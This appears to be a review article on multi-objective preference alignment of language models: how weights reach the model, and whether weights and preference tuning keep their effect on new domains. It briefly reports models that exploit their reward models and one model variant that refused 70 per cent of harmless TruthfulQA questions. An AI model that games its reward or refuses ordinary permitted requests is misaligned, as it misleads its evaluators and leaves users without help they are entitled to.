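# How well multi-objective alignment of language models generalises to new domains, and what this means for interpretability and robustness

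## What is multi-objective alignment, and what does its control promise?

Multi-objective alignment is a family of methods for training a language model towards several goals at once and adjusting the balance between them afterwards. These goals, or objectives, are qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity, humour and faithfulness to a source text. They often conflict. For example, a full answer to a question about explosives may help the person asking but endanger others, while a refusal is safe but unhelpful. Developers usually choose one compromise during training, which then applies to every user. With a multi-objective method, a developer or user can change the compromise by adjusting a set of numbers, such as 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness.

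Researchers tune these methods on a few fixed datasets of ranked answers and mostly test them on the same datasets. Those tests don't show whether the numbers keep their effect on other kinds of text. That depends a good deal on the underlying techniques, which multi-objective alignment inherits from single-objective alignment.

### From ranked answers to a trained model

The raw material is a preference dataset: a fixed collection of prompts, each with answers that people or other models have ranked. To turn rankings into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

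$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent.

A reward model is a network that learns to produce such scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe. Developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole to make the recorded rankings as probable as possible. In practice they minimise this loss, where $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost:

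$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the loser one point above the winner. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change the loss, because the formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. The loss also has no term for prompts outside the dataset.

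The language model then learns from the reward model by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the same network before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalised. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the model close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

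Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The two-part objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability under the reference model grows or shrinks with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

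$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability. The original DPO is offline because it learns from a fixed set of pairs. In online versions, the current model generates new answers during training, and a reward model or another judge ranks them.

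### Several scores, one set of weights

With $N$ objectives there are $N$ scores for each answer, and together they form a reward vector $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1(x,y), \dots, r_N(x,y))$. The preference weights $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$ express how much each objective should count. None may be negative, and they sum to 1. Linear scalarisation turns the vector back into one number by taking the weighted sum:

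$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, give the standard multi-objective goal, which is the RLHF objective above with $r_{\mathbf{w}}$ in place of $r$.

Different weights should lead to different models, and the useful ones lie on the Pareto front. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for a model's average score on objective $i$. A model $\pi$ is on the front if no other attainable model $\pi'$ satisfies

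$$J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi)\ \text{for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad J_k(\pi') > J_k(\pi)\ \text{for some } k.$$

Such a model cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that the true front is unknown in real applications, since better data or training might push it outwards. The curves that researchers plot show only the trade-offs that a particular procedure achieved.

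Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that a model which maximises a weighted sum of objectives must lie on the front if every weight is above zero, because improving one objective without worsening another would raise the sum. If a weight is zero, the guarantee weakens, and it may be possible to improve the ignored objective without worsening the others. They also cite Das and Dennis (1997), who found that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on the front.

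A small example shows where the unevenness comes from. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Answer A lists the combinations and the gas each one gives off. Answer B warns against mixing anything and gives the number of a poison helpline. On scales from 0 to 1, A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, while B scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. If $w$ is the weight on harmlessness and $1 - w$ the weight on helpfulness, A's total is $0.9 - 0.6w$ and B's is $0.5 + 0.4w$. The totals are equal at $w = 0.4$, so the preferred answer changes from A to B as $w$ rises past that value.

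| Weight on harmlessness | Total for A | Total for B | Chance that an ideally trained model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 98% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | over 99% |

The last column uses the exact solution of the RLHF objective, assuming that A and B are the only possible answers, that the reference model gives each half the time, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Moving the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the probability of B by 38 percentage points, while moving it from 0.8 to 1.0 raises it by less than two.

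The flipping point equals A's lead in helpfulness divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead in harmlessness, here $0.4/(0.4+0.6)$. It therefore depends on the pair of answers and the scale of each score. If the harmlessness model used half the range and scored the same answers 0.15 and 0.45, the flipping point would move to 0.57. Changing the weight also can't select every compromise on the front. For example, a third answer with 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness is on the front because neither A nor B beats it on both objectives, but no weight gives it the highest total.

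### How the weights reach the model

The most direct method trains a separate model for every weight setting. MORLHF does this with reinforcement learning, and MODPO does it with a DPO-style loss. Like nearly all the alternatives, this method assumes that a weighted sum of the objectives captures what the user wants. It assumes little else, but it needs a lot of compute. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 requires 11 models for two objectives and 66 for three. On one helpfulness–harmlessness task, Lee and colleagues measured 102 hours of GPU time for 11 such models, compared with about 19 for training one model per objective and combining the two.

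Rame and colleagues combine them by averaging. They train one model per objective from a shared starting point and then average the networks' parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that training adjusts, in the proportions the user asks for:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \theta_i$$

They hypothesise that an averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the same average of the original models' scores, and that the averaged models together cover the Pareto front. On summarisation with LLaMA-7b, a small open model, the averaged models traced a front close to that of separately trained ones, slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. The supporting proof covers only a simplified case, in which the parameters stay close together. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues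 (2025) instead train two models for each objective, one on the original rankings and one on the reversed rankings. They subtract the second model's parameters from the first's and add the difference to a base model, scaled by a multiplier the user chooses. These multipliers need not sum to 1.

Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, leaves the parameters alone and mixes the models' predictions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from the exact solution given above. If each single-objective model has the form $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$, then

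$$\prod_{i} \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big),$$

which is the ideal model for the weighted sum. For whole answers the identity is exact. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, however, so the method applies the product at each step and accepts an approximation. It needs models with the same tokenizer, each close to its own optimum under the same kind of penalty, and it has to run all of them at once. With three equally weighted objectives it beat parameter averaging by 12.8 per cent in overall reward. Shi and colleagues also proved that under a KL penalty the best model for a given weighting need not lie among the parameter averages at all.

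The method that takes the least computation at the moment of use is to put the request into the prompt. SteerLM, from 2023, is an early example. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), an attribute prediction model labels a collection of answers for qualities such as helpfulness, and the language model then trains on prompts that carry those labels. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that the original version learned from answers in existing datasets, with an optional later round of training on its own answers. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the prompt format, a list of attributes and levels before the question, as a baseline. The method relies on a model being able to write a top-rated answer on request once it has seen what one looks like. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training does not explicitly enforce a match between the answer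 and the requested values, and a revised version, SteerLM 2.0, tries to do so.

Yang and colleagues also use target scores in their method, Rewards-in-Context (RiC). They score every training answer with the reward models and write the scores into its prompt. When the model is used, they convert the user's weights into target scores, using the lowest and highest score of each objective in the training data. With two objectives, their preferred conversion sets the target to the maximum for any objective with a weight of at least 0.5. Raising the harmlessness weight from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore leaves the harmlessness target unchanged and cuts the helpfulness target from 80 to 40 per cent of its range.

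Other methods put the weights themselves in the prompt. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) draw a random weight setting at each training step, sample two answers from the current model, and label the one with the higher weighted sum as the winner. This repeats the comparison between A and B from the example thousands of times, with a DPO update after each. The result depends on which weights are drawn in training. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On Reddit summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights kept the model near a single trade-off. Gupta and colleagues could avoid both failures by choosing the mix of weights to suit the task, and MAESTRO, a method from Lee and colleagues, adapts the mix automatically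 during training. Even so, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also writes weights into the prompt. Its method, MOC, maximises the weighted sum while penalising the distance between the average reward vector and the weight vector, so a weight of 0.7 is also partly a target for the score. The paper motivates the penalty with a toy simulation of a fisherman who can fish or gather wood. Training on the plain weighted sum gave solutions dominated by one activity, whatever proportion the weights specified.

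Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and selects among its outputs. In the simplest form, the model drafts several answers, the reward models score each draft, and the user receives the one with the highest weighted sum of scores. Lee and colleagues describe a more elaborate method, RMOD, which also uses a frozen model but recomputes the least favourable weights at every step of generation, so the user need not specify any. These methods assume that the scores are accurate for the given prompt and that the frozen model can produce a good answer.

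So the same 0.7 may be a coefficient in a training goal, a proportion of parameters, an exponent, a target score or a phrase in a prompt. Shi and colleagues wrote that parameter averaging relies on an unproven hypothesis and prompting on "unguaranteed OOD generalization ability" (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning drawn from a different source than the training data), and that both cause problems for interpretability and robustness. This is more a hypothesis worth testing than a finding, because it comes from their review of related work and favours their own method, and their main experiments did not include prompted models.

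### The three promises

The simplest promise is that raising the weight on an objective makes the model do better on it. He and colleagues claim a clear monotonic relationship between the weights a user enters and the results. For two objectives and an exact maximiser of the weighted sum, this follows logically. If more weight on harmlessness produced a less harmless model, that model would have to be more helpful to score highest. But then it would also have scored highest under the old weights, which counted helpfulness for more. The argument requires perfect optimisation, no KL penalty, and the same prompts and reward models before and after the weights change. Real systems meet none of these conditions fully. Researchers also tend to test the promise with the same reward models that steered the training, and Gupta and colleagues concede that a language model can learn to exploit these.

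Some papers also lead users to expect steps of predictable size. Liang and colleagues report smooth shifts as they scale their parameter differences, and Gupta and colleagues report evenly spaced points along the front. The cleaning-products example shows that equal steps don't always have equal effects, so only a weaker claim is defensible, that someone who has measured the response to each setting once can rely on it afterwards. Even that response can be abrupt. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun, using three different weights on harmlessness. At zero it listed game animals, at one half it gave a similar list and added advice about laws and licences, and at full weight it declined to answer.

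Finally, qualities that nobody asked to change should stay the same. Liang and colleagues make a strong form of this claim, that adding a new preference does not disrupt the existing ones. Helpfulness may still fall when harmlessness rises, because the weights exist to trade one for the other, but all other qualities, such as accuracy, fluency and tone, should hold steady. A weighted sum has no term for these qualities unless someone includes one, and often only the KL penalty keeps them close to those of the reference model. Methods that train purely by imitation lack even that penalty. For example, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reports that, on dialogue data, its own version of SteerLM drifted away from the starting model and reached a very large perplexity, which means that the model's text had become highly improbable as ordinary language.

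## What counts as a new domain, and what have these methods been tested on?

The promises attached to preference weights are about how a model's scores respond when someone changes a setting. Researchers measure that response with each objective's average score, $J_i$, which depends on the prompts as well as the weights:

$$J_i(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\mathbf{w})}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

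Here $D$ is the dataset that supplies the prompts. When moving a method from the laboratory to real use, a developer may change the weights on the objectives, add an objective, use different prompts, replace the model that writes the answers, or apply a different standard of quality. Papers call success under any of these changes "generalisation".

### Five changes under one name

New weights are usually the mildest change. If a developer trained a model with humour weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a user enters 0.37, the prompts, objectives and reward models are all familiar, and the model only has to interpolate between two close settings. The settings are much further apart in an example from He and colleagues. Asked about getting close to a crocodile, their model MOC suggests approaching slowly or distracting it with food when all the weight is on helpfulness, and recommends enchantments when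 half the weight is on humour.

A new objective is a quality that training did not cover. For example, a user may want readable answers from a model trained only for helpfulness and honesty. If nobody has collected rankings for readability, the model has to rely on whatever it already associates with the word. If the developer does train for readability, it is an open question whether the model will still score as well on helpfulness and honesty.

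With new prompts, the weights and objectives stay the same, but the requests come from a different source than the training data. For example, a model trained on questions about crime and drugs may have to summarise a contract. Unseen questions from the training dataset are a much weaker test, because their topics, length and style are familiar. Researchers routinely set aside such questions to check whether a model has memorised the ones it was trained on.

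Answers can change even when the prompts don't. A reward model trained to rank short, clumsy answers may later be used to rank long, polished ones because the language model has improved or been replaced.

Finally, the standard for judging an answer can change even when the prompt and the answer stay the same, as when an engineering forum and a cooking forum value different things in a reply. Liang and colleagues scored several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for harmlessness. Their preference model gave 5.57 to a version made by parameter averaging and −1.59 to one trained with BFPO, a relative of DPO. GPT-4o also rated the averaged version higher, by 8.6 to 5.9. But Perspective API, an automated classifier from Google Jigsaw, rated the averaged version's answers as slightly more harmful, 0.066 against 0.051. Changing the scorer can therefore reverse the ranking even if the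 models and prompts stay the same.

Passing a test on one of these changes is little evidence of how a model will handle the others, because each test holds the rest fixed. A model can respond smoothly to every weight between 0 and 1 on familiar dialogue but erratically on contracts, since the training loss has no term for them. It can follow a new instruction to be readable without having learned what lawyers consider readable. And a program that improves the answers of ten different models, as judged by GPT-4, may not produce answers that a doctor would judge to be better.

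### Four methods and their tests

Besides MOC and Liang and colleagues' Preference Vector, two other methods are useful cases because they change different parts of the system. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind Rewards-in-Context, or RiC) trains a separate model to rewrite another model's answers. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the language model frozen and trains a reward model that receives the weights on the objectives and guides each next token.

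Several datasets recur in these papers. HH-RLHF contains dialogues ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF contains answers with separate labels for the same two qualities, and UltraFeedback contains general requests with rankings from GPT-4. IMHI covers mental health analysis.

| Method | Training data | Test data | Objectives | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC, He and colleagues | HH-RLHF prompts | No other source named for the unseen-weights test | Helpfulness, with harmlessness or humour | Weights |
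| MetaAligner, Yang and colleagues | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, IMHI | The same datasets | Nine in training, six more added by description | Objectives; answers from ten models |
| PARM, Lin and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF; in a separate run, HH-RLHF | Held-out parts of the same dataset | Helpfulness and harmlessness; also humour on HH-RLHF | Answers, when guiding a larger model |
| Preference Vector, Liang and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF mixed with four other sources | Helpfulness and harmlessness; later honesty and psychological support | Prompts and standards, at fixed settings; objectives, after more training |

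He and colleagues make the most explicit claim about generalisation. They trained MOC on 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and tested it on what they call unseen preferences. To get these, they drew four groups of random whole numbers between 1 and 100, divided each number by 100 to set the weight on one objective, and gave the remaining weight to the other. They compared the results with RiC's on two measures.

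The first measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region of scores that a set of results beats, counted from a fixed poor reference point. It grows when the trade-off curve moves outwards or covers a wider range. It ignores which weight produced which result, so shuffling the labels on the settings would leave it unchanged. Control shows up only in Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the weights with the order of the results:

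$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of settings, $N_c$ is the number of pairs of settings whose results are in the right order, and $N_d$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order. The value is 1 when every pair is in the right order.

| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume in the four groups | Kendall's tau in the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | MOC | 17.0, 19.7, 17.4, 19.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
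| Humour and helpfulness | RiC | 16.7, 16.3, 16.3, 16.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | MOC | 15.0, 14.1, 13.3, 15.6 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | RiC | 9.5, 10.4, 9.3, 9.7 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 |

MOC kept a perfect order in all eight cases, but the groups were probably small, since RiC's tau values of 0.8 and 0.6 are what one or two misordered pairs among five settings would produce. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the steps. He and colleagues calculate it from the angle between the two scores, as seen from a reference point, so it tracks their balance. If the weight on harmlessness rose and a model's helpfulness fell while its harmlessness stayed constant, the model would still get a perfect tau.

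As far as the paper describes the experiment, only the weights were new. The pairs of reward models were the same as in training, and He and colleagues name no new source of prompts. They call the test interpolation because the training settings include both extremes, so every valid setting lies between two used in training. The training settings are 0.1 apart, so no setting is more than 0.05 from one of them. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that MOC handles new trade-offs "even when they significantly differ from those encountered during training".

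In an appendix on generalisation to different datasets and reward models, the same paper reports that MOC reached a hypervolume of 17.6 on Reddit summaries, against 14.1 for RiC, with summary quality and faithfulness as the objectives. The paper doesn't describe applying the dialogue-trained model to Reddit, so this is evidence that the training recipe works on a second dataset, not that a trained model's weights keep their effect there. Control was weaker with three objectives. Across 11 settings, tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour, this time calculated from each objective's own score. He and colleagues scored everything with reward models, and they acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

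MetaAligner's test of new objectives is older, and its results are best treated as historical. The rewriting models have 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and were based on TinyLLaMA and Llama 2. Each model receives a question, an answer and a list of objectives described in words, with an instruction to improve the answer. Yang and colleagues took 2,700 UltraFeedback requests, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answer them, and asked MetaAligner to improve the answers on the four objectives it had learned from that dataset. They then added six objectives it had not learned, one at a time, labelled specific, factual, readable, fair, repeat and length.

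The win rate measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the dataset's reference answer. With the 7-billion-parameter version, naming an objective raised its win rate by 25 percentage points for specificity, 14.5 for factual accuracy and 17.5 for readability. The average win rate over all six objectives reached 48.5 per cent with that version and 61 per cent with the largest, while the smallest improved most objectives only a little. Adding fairness raised the win rate for fairness but lowered those for readability and factual accuracy.

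So MetaAligner could act on objectives that had no rankings of their own. Larger versions did this better, so current models would probably do better still. The novelty was limited, however, because "factual" is close to "truthful", one of the training objectives, and UltraFeedback was a training dataset. GPT-4, the judge, had also supplied that dataset's rankings, so its judgements were not a new standard. MetaAligner also doesn't use numerical weights, so a user can include or omit an objective but can't give it a weight of 70 per cent.

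Yang and colleagues' main experiment is a better test of new answers. They trained MetaAligner on the weaker and stronger answers already in the datasets, then had it correct the output of ten other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. They report 300 changes in win rate, of which 299 are gains. The exception is that the smallest version of MetaAligner lowered the harmlessness win rate of Claude's answers by 3.8 points, although it raised Llama-2-Chat-7B's by 10. Gains also tended to be smaller when the model being corrected was larger. The effect of the correction therefore depends on which model wrote the answer, even when the prompts are the same.

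PARM's test of new answers does involve weights on the objectives. At each step, the method multiplies the frozen model's probability for every possible next token by the reward model's probability and rescales the products. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 8,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and used it to guide Alpaca models of 7 and 65 billion parameters. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1 on 1,500 test examples held out at random from the same dataset. Hypervolume was 113 with the smaller model and 122 with the larger one, both higher than for GenARM, an earlier method that trains one reward model per objective.

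Lin and colleagues measure control by the weighted sum of the scores, averaged over all $M$ settings:

$$\text{MIP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{w}_m^{\top}\,\mathbf{r}_m$$

PARM's value was 2.59 with the smaller model and 3.46 with the larger one. These figures don't measure control alone, because a model that ignored the weights and scored highly on every objective would also do well. The trade-off curves are more informative. Lin and colleagues report that PARM's results were spread more evenly than GenARM's on both models, which suggests that changing the weights still had a useful range of effects when the frozen model was nine times as large. They also ran a three-objective test on HH-RLHF, with 36 weight settings, but trained a new reward model for it. They did not test either reward model on the other dataset's prompts.

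Preference Vector is the only one of the four tested on prompts from outside its training dataset. Liang and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and built two test sets of 900 prompts, each with a third drawn from that dataset. The rest of the harmlessness set came from HarmfulQA and ToxicChat, and the rest of the helpfulness set came from TruthfulQA and UltraFeedback. With both multipliers at 1 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o rated Preference Vector first of five methods for helpfulness and third for harmlessness. Human ratings were similar. These results are averages over mixed sets, so they could hide a poor result on one source.

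A developer who compares models only by their average helpfulness and harmlessness scores can pick one that refuses far more harmless questions. Liang and colleagues' DPO model refused 10 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, which are harmless and rarely justify a refusal. They also built a variant with PPO in place of DPO. Their preference models scored the variant higher on both helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25), but it refused 70 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions.

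To test control, the team gave each multiplier five values from −1 to 1 and scored all 25 combinations with preference models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The smooth shifts they report come from this grid, and the main text does not report a separate grid for each source of prompts. Each new objective they tested required new training. On a smaller Llama model, adding psychological support raised its score from −1.92 to 6.49, while helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.04, harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91 and honesty from −1.17 to −1.86. Adding honesty instead of psychological support raised helpfulness to 2.27. These changes qualify the claim that a new preference leaves the existing ones undisturbed.

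### The missing comparison

To settle whether these methods generalise to a new domain, a team could train one model on dataset A and freeze it. They would then run the same series of objective weights on prompts from A and from an unrelated dataset B, and score both sets of answers by the same standard. If the weights keep their effect, the scores on B should move in the same order as on A and by similar amounts, and qualities that the team did not try to change should stay the same.

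*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing whether the same weight has the same effect on two datasets. Its method, MCA, needs no training of the language model. For each objective, it uses one prompt that encourages the quality and one that discourages it, compares the next-token probabilities under the two, and combines these contrasts according to the user's weights. Fu and colleagues plotted trade-off curves between helpfulness and harmlessness on both HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, using the same two language models. But they used different reward models for the two datasets, and since MCA builds its prompts using a reward model, the prompts probably differed too. The curves therefore can't show whether a weight of 0.7, for example, does the same thing on both datasets.

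The two datasets seem to pose different problems. Prompts in HH-RLHF are on average about eight times as long as those in SafeRLHF, and the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in one model's answers was −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF. Fu and colleagues observe that the relationship between objectives can change with circumstances. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference in correlation comes from the prompts and how much from the reward models.

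The other papers don't supply the missing result either, even when combined. He and colleagues tested many weight settings on one kind of prompt, while Liang and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt at one setting. A model could match both results and still make the same sensible compromise on every unfamiliar prompt, whatever weights the user entered.

None of these five studies provides direct evidence that preference weights keep their effect in a new domain. Any answer has to be inferred from evidence about parts of the system: whether preference tuning carries over to other data, whether reward models still rank unfamiliar answers correctly, and whether objectives conflict to the same degree when the prompts change.

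## Does preference tuning on one dataset carry over to another domain?

Preference weights build on ordinary preference tuning, which trains a model towards one standard of quality. If ordinary tuning stops helping when the prompts change, the weights are unlikely to do better. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests whether ordinary tuning still helps after such a change, using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The study does not use preference weights, so it provides only indirect evidence about multi-objective alignment.

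### Three changes of domain

Each experiment has a source domain, with ranked answers for training, and a target domain, with prompts and answers but no rankings. The summarisation experiment goes from Reddit posts to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The question-answering experiment goes from an engineering forum to a cooking forum, both on Reddit. The safety experiment uses PKU-SafeRLHF and goes from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence and physical harm.

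Training normally began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which taught the model to imitate given answers. A preference method then taught it to favour the better ones. Three of the five preference methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, are offline. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on each answer. ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) trains the model to imitate the winning answer and penalises the losing one in the same step, without a reference model.

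PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are online, and both need a reward model, which the team trained on the source rankings. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely.

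GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the trained model's summaries and answers to forum questions with human-written references. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won. On 60 forum questions per domain, GPT-5-nano agreed with individual human annotators 62 to 80 per cent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69 to 77 per cent of the time. For summaries, the team cited earlier validation studies, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

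The table gives win rates when both stages used source data only. The source domain comes first in each cell.

| Training | Llama, Reddit / news | OLMo, Reddit / news | Llama, engineering / cooking | OLMo, engineering / cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 / 16.0 | 41.8 / 39.1 | 54.6 / 61.4 | 60.7 / 57.3 |
| SFT only | 59.6 / 36.1 | 43.1 / 39.0 | 60.7 / 60.1 | 61.3 / 64.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 / 58.1 | 40.7 / 41.7 | 60.7 / 61.5 | 60.3 / 57.5 |
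| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 / 51.1 | 40.9 / 39.6 | 61.0 / 59.0 | 62.7 / 58.6 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0 / 35.3 | 67.3 / 54.0 | 54.1 / 58.3 | 53.3 / 48.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 / 59.7 | 48.2 / 41.7 | 55.1 / 58.1 | 61.0 / 58.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 / 58.8 | 51.1 / 42.8 | 54.9 / 62.0 | 61.5 / 58.3 |

These are single values without error bars, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### What the generalisation gap hides

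Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. They base this mainly on the generalisation gap, which is the score on the source domain minus the score on the target domain. On Llama's summaries, the gap is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO.

But the two models are almost equally good at summarising news, with win rates of 58.1 and 58.8. DPO's gap is larger because it did 27 points better on Reddit. On these figures, a developer who only needs news summaries has little reason to prefer either model, but one who also needs Reddit summaries would do better with DPO.

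The untuned Llama model already had a gap of 29.0. If $G_0$ is that initial gap, and $\Delta S$ and $\Delta T$ are the improvements on the source and target, the gap after training is

$$G = G_0 + \Delta S - \Delta T.$$

For DPO this is $29.0 + 44.9 - 42.1 = 31.8$, and for GRPO it is $29.0 + 17.6 - 42.8 = 3.8$. DPO therefore improved news summaries by almost as much as Reddit summaries. DPO's result looks a little worse when the baseline is the SFT model, because the preference stage alone added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news. GRPO's preference stage added 3 points on Reddit and 23 on news.

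Part of the gap may come from the evaluation rather than the training, because the judge compares Reddit and news summaries with different sets of human references, and one set may be easier to beat. After SFT on news articles alone, Llama still won more often on Reddit (66.2 per cent) than on news (54.9 per cent), so specialising in Reddit can't explain that difference.

A small gap can also mean that training failed. PPO's gap on Llama was −15.4 because its win rate on Reddit fell to 44.3 per cent, 15 points below the SFT model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting during unstable training. On OLMo, source-only DPO produced hardly any improvement to carry over, so its gap of −1.0 doesn't show near-perfect transfer. Compared with the untuned model, its win rate fell by a point on Reddit and rose by less than three on news.

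OLMo could learn from the same Reddit rankings when its SFT stage included both Reddit and news. DPO then reached 87.8 per cent on Reddit and 66.9 per cent on news, and the gap grew to 20.9 points. Of the two DPO models, the one with the smaller gap scores 25 points lower on news.

The team also ran DPO and GRPO on both models after three kinds of SFT (source, mixed and target data). In these six summarisation comparisons, GRPO had the smaller gap five times but the higher win rate on news only three times, and its lead was about a point in two of those three.

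A run that skipped SFT gives better evidence of over-specialisation. Llama trained directly with DPO on Reddit rankings won 85.2 per cent of comparisons on Reddit but only 38.3 per cent on news. SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO raised the news figure by 20 points, and SFT on both Reddit and news raised it by 30. The order of SFT datasets can matter too. Without preference training, Llama reached 56.4 per cent on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2 per cent after SFT on Reddit and then news. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that learning the news style early gives later training a stable basis. This doesn't obviously explain why SFT on Reddit and then news gave a worse result than SFT on news alone, which reached 54.9 per cent.

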